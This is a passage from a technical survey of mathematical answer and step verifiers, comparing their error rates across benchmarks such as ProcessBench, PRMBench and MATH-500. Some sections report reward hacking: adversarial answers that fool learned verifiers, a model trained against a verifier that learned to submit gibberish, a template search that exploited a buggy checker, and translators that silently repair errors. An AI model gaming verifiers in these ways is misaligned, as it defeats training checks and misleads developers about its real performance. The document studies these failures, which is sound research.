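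Ray also ran existing software on 100 of the generated cases. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the reference value, but not in the final-answer form that Ray's contract requires, so they count as false positives only under that contract. A stricter SymPy-based checker accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. However, it parsed only 76% of the inputs, compared with 90% for Math-Verify, which could lead to more false rejections on a wider range of correct answers.

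Three of these audits tested Math-Verify, with very different results. It rejected 5% to 12% of correct answers in the mathematics sets of Huang and colleagues, 20% of Xin's equivalent rewrites in its default configuration, and none of Ray's 40 correct responses. Its false-positive rate was at most about 2% on ordinary model answers and zero on off-by-one answers, but 17% on Ray's adversarial cases. A checker's measured error rate therefore depends on its configuration and the inputs used to test it.

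### Rules that test internal relations

None of these audits tested a checker on single mathematical steps. *FinVerBench* (2026) provides a closer analogue from accounting. It tested a rule-based verifier that checked 15 relations between entries in financial statements, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. Like a step checker, the verifier looks for internal inconsistencies and needs no answer key.

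The checker raised no false alarms on clean statements, but the benchmark's construction guaranteed this because the 15 relations hold exactly in the clean data. It caught every planted error in the links between statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors, 32% of errors of magnitude and 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years. If a missed error counts as a false positive, the false-positive rate was 69% for arithmetic errors and 0% for linkage errors. The false-negative rate was 0% throughout.

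The size of an error had almost no effect on whether the verifier caught it. The verifier caught any deviation in the relations it checked and missed even large errors in the rest, so its false-positive rate depended almost entirely on which relations it checked. When it detected an error, it identified the faulty field in only 62.6% of cases, because a broken relation does not show which of its entries is wrong.

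Greater coverage usually requires a translation step, which introduces errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a system with 84.5% precision that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Answer-matching rules reach 99% precision, although the test sets differ. Most of the system's wrong acceptances probably come from the translation.

### Language-model verifiers and reward models for whole solutions

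*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model verifier on MATH-500. The rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while the language model produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

These percentages are shares of all 500 items, so they understate the error rates. The language model wrongly accepted 168 items and wrongly rejected 81, so between 168 and 419 items were wrong and between 81 and 332 were right. Its false-positive rate was therefore at least 40% (168 of 419), and its false-negative rate was at least 24% (81 of 332). If both verifiers judged the same answers, the rule-based checker's 52 false rejections imply a false-negative rate of at least 16% (52 of 332).

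The difference matters for J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates and determines the direction of learning when errors are random. If 33.6% and 16.2% were error rates, J would be 0.50, and training should work. But the true rates depend on how the 500 items split into right and wrong, and a split that lowers one rate raises the other. No possible split gives a J above 0.04, so this verifier, with 249 wrong verdicts out of 500, was at best barely better than chance. The rule-based checker's J could be as high as 0.84.

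Other language-model verifiers do much better when they can compare an answer with a key. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four mathematics sets, Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 89.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small general model for mathematics. Its false-positive rate, estimated in the same way as Math-Verify's, was about 10%. On ordinary answers, a learned verifier can match a rule-based one. xVerify-3B-Ia, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, had a false-positive rate of about 2%, similar to Math-Verify's, and rejected 7.5% of correct answers, compared with 12.3% for Math-Verify.

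Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which a language model re-examines the answers that the rule rejects and can overrule the rejection. Compared with the rule alone, this can only reduce false negatives and add false positives. With one small language model on Skywork-OR1, the false-negative rate fell from 12% to 10%, while the estimated false-positive rate rose from 2% to about 8%. The tradeoff was better on DeepscaleR, where the false-negative rate fell by about three points and the false-positive rate rose by one or two. The hybrid suits a rule whose main fault is rejecting correct answers in unusual formats, but unlike a veto, it doesn't guarantee that an answer the rule rejects stays rejected.

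A learned model can also err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured the error rates of two reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both models score a whole response, and the experiment used a threshold to turn each score into a pass or a fail. Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepted 21.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of correct ones.

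The test set contained 747 correct solutions and 747 wrong ones, which the experimenters made by changing numbers in correct solutions. Such changes often produce a false equation or an inconsistency, which an arithmetic checker can catch. AceMath accepted only about 15 of the wrong solutions (2.0%), so a veto by such a checker would have had little to remove and might have added false negatives. The 2.0% rate depends on the threshold, and it is weaker evidence of how AceMath handles solutions with a plausible but invalid argument.

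### How the step-level benchmarks work

Testing a PRM requires solutions whose wrong steps are already known. Three benchmarks provide such solutions in different ways, and their main scores can be only partly converted to error rates.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. A verifier must do the same, and a PRM picks the first step whose score falls below a threshold. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and clean solutions (b). Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low.

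The false-rejection rate is exactly one minus the accuracy on clean solutions, because every failure there is a rejected correct solution. Accuracy on flawed solutions gives only an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because a verifier also fails there if it rejects the solution but points to the wrong step. The F1 score alone does not show how accurate a verifier is on each half. A verifier can score 70 by being 70% accurate on both halves, or by accepting every clean solution and locating only 54% of the errors.

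The January 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on developing PRMs gives both accuracies for many models. The table shows two of these models on the MATH and olympiad-level Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd was trained on labels derived from sampled continuations, while the Qwen PRM was trained on labels of this kind that a language-model judge had filtered.

| PRM and problem set | First error located | Clean solutions accepted | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
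|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, MATH | 18.0% | 82.0% | 29.5 | At most 82% | 18% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Omni-MATH | 14.2% | 73.0% | 23.8 | At most 86% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH | 68.0% | 90.4% | 77.6 | At most 32% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Omni-MATH | 55.2% | 83.0% | 66.3 | At most 45% | 17% |

Both PRMs did worse on flawed solutions than on error-free ones, and worse on harder problems. Newer PRMs may well do better. Still, the pattern suggests that a rule-based checker could help, provided it can test for the errors the PRM misses.

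*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on planted errors. A language model rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw, such as a redundant step, a circular argument, a contradiction or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Because the category of each flaw is known, the results can show which kinds a PRM misses, though planted flaws may differ from those that models make on their own.

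The PRMBench score averages two F1 values, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the score depends on how common wrong steps are. For example, a PRM with a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 10% would score about 71 if one step in five were wrong, but about 61 if one in twenty were. Converting the score into error rates therefore requires the underlying counts. The same Qwen PRM scored 65.5, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

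*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used recent, difficult problems and solutions by frontier models. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Its measures include balanced accuracy, which is the ordinary mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and balanced F1, which is their harmonic mean. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so 70% corresponds to a J of 0.40.

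Balanced accuracy (m) and balanced F1 (h) together determine a verifier's two error rates, but not which rate applies to correct steps and which to wrong ones. The share of correct steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches are, in either order, m + √(m² − mh) and m − √(m² − mh). With m = 0.70 and h = 0.60, these are about 96% and 44%. The verifier then either accepts 96% of correct steps and misses 56% of wrong ones, or catches 96% of wrong steps and rejects 56% of correct ones. The first case leaves many false positives for a rule-based checker to catch, and the second leaves very few.

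### What PRMs miss and where their labels go wrong

In the PRMBench tests, redundant and circular steps were especially hard for PRMs to detect. A rule-based checker would not help much with these, because every equation in them can be true. It would help more with false equations in fluent prose, since Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that PRMs respond to surface form more than to logical validity.

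Part of the problem lies in the training labels. Labels from sampled continuations reflect the chance of success after a step rather than the step's validity, and a short calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a completion from some step reaches the known answer with probability q. With eight completions, a hard label marks the step as correct with probability

1 − (1 − q)^8.

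If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 10% of the time, the step is labeled correct 57% of the time. If a step is right but only 5% of completions succeed because the problem is hard, it is labeled wrong 66% of the time. More sampling does not solve this, since with 32 completions the wrong step is labeled correct 97% of the time. For a soft label, more completions only improve the estimate of q, the probability that a completion succeeds.

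The labels also depend on the model that writes the completions. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes, so more wrong steps end up labeled correct. A PRM trained on such labels learns to give high scores to mistakes that are easy to repair. Math-Shepherd located only 18% of errors on MATH, which is consistent with this, but the two PRMs in the table also differ in their base models and data, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

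A deterministic check does not have this weakness, because it evaluates the step without looking at what follows. Human labels do not have it either, but Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that errors affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K.

### The measured rates together

The table lists the main results. "About" marks a rate estimated from published precision, and "at least" or "at most" marks a limit. The test sets differ too much to rank the verifiers.

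| Verifier | What it checks | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Final answer | About 0.5% to 2% | 5% to 12% | Model answers on four mathematics sets, Huang and colleagues |
| Math-Verify, default | Final answer | 0% | 20% | Off-by-one and equivalent answers, Xin |
| SymPy cascade | Final answer | 16% | 0%, but no verdict on 12.7% | Off-by-one and equivalent answers, Xin |
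| Math-Verify | Final answer | 17% | 0% | 100 fuzzed responses, Ray |
| Rule-based checker | Final answer | 0% | At least 16% | MATH-500, Cai and colleagues |
| Accounting rules | 15 relations between entries | 69% for arithmetic errors | 0% | Financial statements, *FinVerBench* |
| Language-model verifier | Final answer | At least 40% | At least 24% | MATH-500, Cai and colleagues |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Final answer | About 2% | 7.5% | Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues |
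| AceMath-7B-RM | Whole response | 2.0% | 39.2% | GSM8K with altered numbers, El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Whole response | 21.6% | 32.4% | GSM8K with altered numbers, El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Each step | At most 32% | 10% | MATH part of ProcessBench, whole solutions |

Rules that compare answers usually err by rejecting correct ones. But the SymPy cascade and the accounting rules show that a deterministic program can also accept many errors, and AceMath shows that a learned model can be strict. A verifier's errors depend at least as much on what it tests and where its designer sets the threshold as on whether it is learned.

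### When the model being judged changes

A fixed test set shows how a verifier handles the mistakes in that set, but the model's mistakes change during training, even if no one intends to fool the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same verifier, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

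Training a model against a verifier also makes the mistakes that the verifier accepts more common. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with adversarial answers to 471 problems, using 13 patterns such as a lone bracket, meaningless text or a confident opening phrase. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had a false-positive rate of about 10% on ordinary answers, accepted 44% of the nearly empty answers and 78% of wrong answers that came with an explanation. xVerify-3B-Ia had similar accuracy on ordinary answers but accepted at most 1.1% of adversarial answers for any of six representative patterns.

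A verifier can become more accurate on a fixed set of answers and yet easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on labelled answers. On answers that the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it accepted 35% of wrong answers with an adversarial opening, up from 22%, and a model trained against it learned to submit single symbols and gibberish.

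The same kind of search can exploit a deterministic checker if it has a suitable bug. Ray let a simple program choose among response templates and observe only the reward. With the buggy mathematics checker, the program found a wrong response that earned a reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. When the search kept and varied the successful templates, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of responses were correct by the strict checker's standard. The search found no such exploits in the strict checker, but it could only use templates from a fixed pool, whereas a language model can write responses outside that pool.

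Error rates measured on a fixed set of solutions can also fail to predict which verifier is better for training. AceMath has a J of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM. If errors were random and the rates stayed the same during training, a model should learn faster with AceMath. Yet when El Mansouri and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model against each verifier without correcting for errors, it reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. A small Qwen model also did better with Llama3.1-8B-ORM, but by a narrower margin. One possible reason is that the rates were measured on solutions with altered numbers, which may not resemble the models' own mistakes.

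Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives continuously by sending a random sample of the rule's rejections to a small language-model verifier and counting how many it overturns. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the verifier overturns 8 of 60 sampled rejections. The estimate is then about 80 false negatives among all 600 rejections, which gives a false-negative rate of 80 out of 480 correct answers, or 17%. If three of the eight reversals are mistakes, the true rate is closer to 11%. The method also treats every answer the rule accepts as correct, so it cannot detect when a model has learned to produce wrong answers that the rule accepts.

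## Tests on finding the wrong step in mathematical solutions

A deterministic tool can run each time a system judges a step, or only beforehand, to label a PRM's training data. A tool that only labels training data can make the PRM approve wrong steps less often, but it can't block the wrong approvals that still occur.

Researchers have tested both designs by measuring how well they find errors in existing solutions. None of the four systems below enforces a strict false-positive floor. Even in systems that run the tool at judgment time, a language model writes the tool's input, reads its output and gives the verdict, so the model can still approve a step that failed a check.

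### Tools that run while a step is judged

In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) built MATH-VF, a four-stage system that combines existing tools with a prompted language model, DeepSeek-V3, without any training.

1. The language model rewrites the problem and solution in SimpleMath, a formal notation based on first-order logic but close to ordinary mathematical writing.
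2. The system links each conclusion to the statements it directly depends on. In almost all solutions, there are at most four of these.
3. The language model, now acting as a critic, receives one conclusion with its premises and decides which calculations or logical tests would settle it.
4. The critic sends these to helper models that operate the tools, including SymPy for algebra and the SMT solver Z3 for logic. It reads the results and gives a verdict.

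Zhou and Zhang collected solutions to MATH-500 problems from four models and measured how often MATH-VF correctly identified whether a solution contained an error. They compared MATH-VF with the same language model checking the original solution step by step without tools.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Share of problems solved | Accuracy of critic without tools | Accuracy of MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
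| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |

MATH-VF gained 2.6 to 6.2 points. The second column is a useful baseline, because a verifier that accepted every solution would be right about as often as the solutions are. On DeepSeek-V3's solutions, the critic without tools did no better than this baseline.

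These accuracies do not separate false positives from false negatives. MATH-VF misjudged 4.3% of DeepSeek-V3's solutions, and 10.5% of the solutions were wrong. If all the misjudgments were false positives, the false-positive rate would be 41%. If they were all false negatives, the false-positive rate would be zero and the false-negative rate about 5%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. MATH-VF's critic received formal statements with only the relevant premises, while the other critic received the whole solution in ordinary language. Some of the gain may come from this difference in input.

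Another baseline translated each solution into a full proof for the proof assistant Coq. Its reported accuracy was between 2.2% and 6.8%, which can't be accuracy in the usual sense, since a program that rejected everything would have scored at least 10.5%. Zhou and Zhang write that fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed Coq, so the figures are probably pass rates for correct solutions. The false-negative rate would then be 93% to 98%. MATH-VF avoids most of these rejections by letting the critic fill gaps between premises and conclusions with its own reasoning, but this makes its guarantee weaker than Coq's.

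ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. MATH-VF had an average F1 of 74.1 on it, compared with 78.3 for the trained PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. MATH-VF was ten points behind on grade-school problems but two points ahead on OlympiadBench, one of the two olympiad-level sets. Zhou and Zhang suggest that splitting a solution into small derivations keeps each one easy to judge even when the problem is hard. They did not run the critic without tools on ProcessBench, so it is unknown how much SymPy and Z3 contributed to these scores.

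Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, instead trained a PRM to use code. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis in words and then a Python script to test the step. The system runs the script and returns its output, and GenPRM answers yes or no. The step's score is the probability GenPRM assigns to "yes". GenPRM can also judge each step eight times and average the scores.

Zhao and colleagues derived the training labels from sampled continuations, but adjusted the method to catch wrong steps from which a model can recover. They labeled a step correct only if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 30% after it, the step is labeled wrong, whereas it would be labeled correct under hard labeling. This change raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2. A larger language model wrote the example analyses and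 scripts. Zhao and colleagues then discarded about half of the solutions because a language-model judge disagreed with at least one label, which left 23,000 training examples.

The seven-billion-parameter GenPRM scored an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench with one judgment per step, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With eight judgments per step, it scored 80.5, higher than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Zhao and colleagues disabled parts of the process to find out where the gain came from. The scores below use eight judgments per step, and the first row shows a separate model trained on the same solutions and labels to answer yes or no directly.

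| What the PRM does before its verdict | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes code, which is not run | 61.5 |
| Writes code and sees the output | 66.5 |
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and code, which is not run | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and code, and sees the output | 80.5 |

Running the code raised F1 by 5.0 points when GenPRM wrote no analysis, but by only 0.6 when it did. The written analysis probably catches most of the errors that the code would have caught. The 0.6-point gain is also small enough to be due to chance, and the ablation gives no margins of error. It reports only F1, so it doesn't show whether the code reduced false positives at the cost of more false negatives. Zhao and colleagues attribute GenPRM's lead over earlier PRMs mainly to finding more wrong steps, but that comparison includes the effect of the written analysis.

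The gains from MATH-VF and GenPRM are hard to compare because the test sets and measures differ. Still, GenPRM's ablation suggests that a tool helps most when the model paired with it does little reasoning.

### How a faulty translation changes the verdict

An example that Zhou and Zhang use to illustrate their critic shows how a false conclusion can pass two formal tools. The premise defines

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1,

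and the conclusion to check is that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0.

The critic first runs a factorization, and the printed result is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Since 3ˣ + 1 is always positive, f(x) is negative exactly when x² − y + 1 is negative. The critic then uses Z3 to check whether x² − y + 1 < 0 and x² ≥ y can both hold. They can't, so the critic marks the conclusion as true.

However, the correct factorization is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y − 1). With this sign, f(x) < 0 means only that x² < y + 1, so x² can equal y. At x = 0 and y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² is not less than y. The conclusion is false, even though Z3 correctly solved the problem it was given.

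The wrong sign may be a misprint in the paper, since SymPy is unlikely to make this mistake. But a language model that copies formulas between tools could make it, and neither tool would detect it. Such a copying error can also cause a false negative. If the model copied a true conclusion, x² < y + 1, as x² < y, a correct calculation would lead to the true conclusion being rejected.

A model may also make a more systematic error by repairing a mistake while translating it, as when the translator wrote 48 for the baker's 42 rolls. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how often this happens. They took proofs from MATH-500 and miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and changed one number or symbol, or removed the justification for one step. Seven models then translated the edited proofs into Lean.

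In one MATH-500 case, the edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², but the translator restored the original 2². The models usually reversed such edits. Among outputs that clearly contained either the edited or the original version, four theorem provers and one general-purpose model kept an average of only 6.3% of the number and symbol edits in proofs. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, two systems built for translating proofs, kept 41.8% and 26.1%. When the edit removed a justification, the models on miniF2F supplied one in 57% to 86% of classifiable outputs. A checker would then approve an argument that the original author never gave.

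Gui and colleagues counted repaired translations whether or not Lean accepted them. An error gets through only if Lean accepts the repair, so these percentages are not false-positive rates. Their prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged repairs. Even so, the results suggest that a translator is least dependable on the wrong steps the checker is supposed to catch.

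Translation failures also cause many false negatives. On the unedited proofs, ProofBridge produced a translation that compiled and matched both the theorem and the proof for 21.3% of miniF2F problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 26.4% of MATH-500 problems. If all the unedited proofs were correct, a verifier that accepted only proofs with such translations would wrongly reject 79% of the miniF2F proofs and 74% of the MATH-500 proofs.

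Wording also affected the outcome. When another model paraphrased the miniF2F proofs without changing their meaning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate rose from 1.2% to 12.7%. A verifier built on such a translator may therefore accept an argument in one wording and reject it in another.

MATH-VF may be less prone to these problems because SimpleMath is closer to ordinary language than Lean is. Zhou and Zhang report that MATH-VF correctly formalized and verified over 90% of statements in MATH-500 solutions. This figure combines coverage with translation accuracy, and they don't explain how they judged whether a translation was correct. Most of the solutions were also right, so the figure is weak evidence of how faithfully the system translates wrong steps.

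### Tools that label the training data

When a tool only labels training data, a translation error can affect what the PRM learns but cannot directly change a later verdict. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, which is designed to keep translation errors out of the labels too. Language models write their solutions in formal notation from the start, and the PRM trains on that notation.

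For logic problems, the Z3 solver receives each step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. The step is valid if these cannot all be true together. For example, deriving B from A and "A implies B" is valid, but deriving C from B and "A implies B" is invalid because both premises can be true while C is false.

For word problems, a language model turns the problem and a proposed answer into a theorem for the proof assistant Isabelle, then writes a proof. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so FoVer checks one step at a time, filling in the others with a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. Each label records whether a step holds, assuming the others do. The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half labeled correct and half labeled wrong.

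One published example shows why a bad translation does little harm here. The formal version of a problem about ages sets a person's age in 2010 equal to their current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes no sense as a description of anyone's age. But the PRM is trained on the same formula and learns only whether each step follows from it. A later step replaces the bracket with 83, which is wrong however the formula is interpreted, and Isabelle labels it as wrong.

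A PRM trained on formal notation might not recognize errors in ordinary language. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, using each solution up to its first error. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The training raised this area from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Both PRMs improved on all four problem sets.

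The skill therefore transfers to ordinary mathematical writing. But the baselines were the same language models without PRM training, so the ProcessBench test doesn't show that formal labels are better than human or sampled ones. The improvement was also much smaller when the PRMs chose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM.

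The area under the curve covers every possible threshold, so it does not give the error rates at any one of them. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make a PRM too strict, which would increase false negatives. In their example, a solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44 in an intermediate step where the exact value did not matter. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, and the trained PRM gave it 0.68.

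Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained on proofs in ordinary language, which brings the translation problem back. A Claude model writes each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a line of Lean, but the PRM is given only the sentences. Claude writes the whole proof in one pass, without feedback from Lean, so the mistakes in the data are ones it made while trying to prove the theorem. Lean then checks the lines in order. Sentences before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones are labeled "incorrect".

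Lean checks the formal line, but the label goes to the corresponding sentence, so an error in the line can cause a correct sentence to be mislabeled. One proof used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, and Lean rejected the step only because the line named the theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept. To catch such cases, the system calls a language model a second time to read the error message and decide whether the error is in the mathematics or the formal code. The model may try once to repair the code.

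An audit showed that this review left many labels wrong. Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Almost all the label errors were therefore correct proofs labeled incorrect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by removing every proof whose first failure fell in a category associated with formal code. In a further audit, the same language-model judge had rated 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in these categories as sound. But it also rated 26 of 60 flagged steps (43%) as sound in the two largest remaining categories. Its ratings may be wrong, but a substantial share of the remaining "incorrect" labels is probably mistaken. The final dataset contains 10,634 proofs from about 17,800 theorem statements, so about 60% of the statements have a usable proof.

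To test the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with 500 GRPO updates. They trained a second copy the same way on PRM800K's human labels. Both copies write out their reasoning before labeling the steps. One of the tests, IMO-GradingBench, contains human-graded olympiad proofs.

| Test and measure | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
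|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, proofs with every step labeled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, first error located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The LeanPRM-trained model did better on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence, since it comes from the same process as the training data. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because humans supplied the labels. But they don't isolate the effect of Lean, because PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers while LeanPRM contains proofs, and training on proofs may itself help a model judge other proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels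 from a language model, which would have separated the two effects.

The exception was ProcessBench, where the PRM800K-trained model led by eight points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the standards differ, since LeanPRM marks a true but unjustified step as wrong, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. In a separate, longer training run, the number of errors that the model placed too early rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but false rejections in the training labels could have the same effect.

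The untrained Qwen model, which is newer and much smaller than MATH-VF's, used no tools but scored about the same F1 (74.3 against 74.1). On a benchmark like ProcessBench, better reasoning in words seems able to replace much of what SymPy and Z3 provided.

In one LeanPRM-Bench proof, a step states a false algebraic identity that Lean's algebra routine rejects. Four commercial models and the PRM800K-trained model all flagged the step, but the verifier from the longer LeanPRM run accepted the entire proof. Lean runs only before the verifier judges a proof. A computer-algebra check at judgment time would have caught the error, provided that the identity reached the checker unchanged.

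### What the reported scores leave out

None of these experiments reports how many of the learned model's wrong approvals the tool overturned, or how many of its correct ones. Both counts are needed to measure the benefit of a floor. The studies differ in how much they report about coverage and translation.

| Study | Evidence on coverage and translation | Main measures of performance |
|---|---|---|
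| Zhou and Zhang (MATH-VF) | One combined figure, over 90% of statements | Accuracy, F1 |
| Zhao and colleagues (GenPRM) | No separate figures in the ablation | F1 |
| Kamoi and colleagues (FoVer) | Labels apply directly to formal steps, so they need no translation | Area under the ROC curve |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues (LeanPRM) | Number of proofs kept, and an audit of wrong labels in each direction | Balanced accuracy, F1, exact labels |
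| Gui and colleagues | Rates of faithful and repaired translations | None for a complete verifier |

A single additional number can be enough to recover the direction of error. On IMO-GradingBench, the PRM800K-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 57.0%, so the share of right proofs it accepted was 14 points higher than the share of wrong ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report that it accepted about 79% of all proofs, of which about 30% were right. If f is the share of wrong proofs accepted, then

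0.3(f + 0.14) + 0.7f = 0.79,

which gives an f of about 75%. The model therefore accepted about 89% of right proofs and 75% of wrong ones.

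## Choosing among sampled solutions with a checker and a reward model

When a system samples many solutions to a problem, a checker can discard some before a reward model ranks the rest. Experiments on this setup measure how often the selected solution has the right answer. They are closer to practical use than tests on finding wrong steps, but they reveal less about the individual steps.

### T1: a veto on whole solutions

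The system of Kang and colleagues, called T1, is the clearest example of a veto. A small language model reads a problem and a finished solution, then writes a Python program that should print True if the solution is correct and False if it is not. T1 runs four such programs per solution, and the solution passes if at least one prints True. Its score is

f × r,

where f is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and r is the score from a learned verifier. The verifier is either a PRM or a generative verifier, which writes a critique that ends in yes or no.

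The rule about the four programs makes the filter lenient. One faulty program cannot reject a correct solution on its own, but it can let a wrong one through by printing True.

Kang and colleagues tested three small models: SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (500 million) and Llama 3.2 (one billion). Each model generated 64 solutions to every problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Fine-tuned copies of the same models wrote the test programs and scored the solutions.

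T1 uses weighted best-of-N, which adds the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the baker's problem end in 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two end in 18, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The totals are 1.5 and 1.7, so the system submits 18. If the filter removes either wrong solution, the system submits 12. Ordinary best-of-N would still submit 18, because the remaining wrong solution has the highest single score.

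The table shows the results for the Llama model with 64 samples. A dash means that there is no reported score.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| PRM | 47.4% | – |
| Generative verifier | 45.4% | 71.9% |
| Filter alone | 52.4% | 73.6% |
| Filter and PRM | 53.2% | – |
| Filter and generative verifier | 50.6% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain came from the filter. Adding the filter to the PRM solved 29 more of the 500 MATH problems, while adding the PRM to the filter solved four more. The generative verifier may not have helped on MATH-500, where it did slightly worse than a majority vote and the filter did better without it. Kang and colleagues conclude that both stages are necessary, but differences this small are weak evidence that the learned stage helps.

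There is better evidence that the tool itself matters. When Kang and colleagues replaced the filter with a second round of checking by the generative verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 was 46.0%, barely above the 45.4% from one round, so checking twice with the same kind of model does not explain the gain. The filter also helped the two smaller models, most of all SmolLM2, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.4% to 39.9% when the filter was added to the generative verifier.

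The precision and recall that Kang and colleagues report for MATH-500 imply that the filter overturned about 53% of the generative verifier's wrong approvals and about 4% of its correct ones. This clearly favours using the filter as a veto.

Kang and colleagues also compared T1 with a version of Themis, an earlier method in which the verifier runs code while writing its critique but makes the final decision itself. Themis did better than the verifiers without tools but worse than T1 with either verifier. For a one-billion-parameter model, letting the tool's result overrule the verifier may therefore work better than offering it as advice, although the two methods differ in other ways, such as how many programs they run.

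### What the filter checks

A language model selects what T1's filter tests, and the filter tests the solution as a whole, so it is not a purely deterministic step checker.

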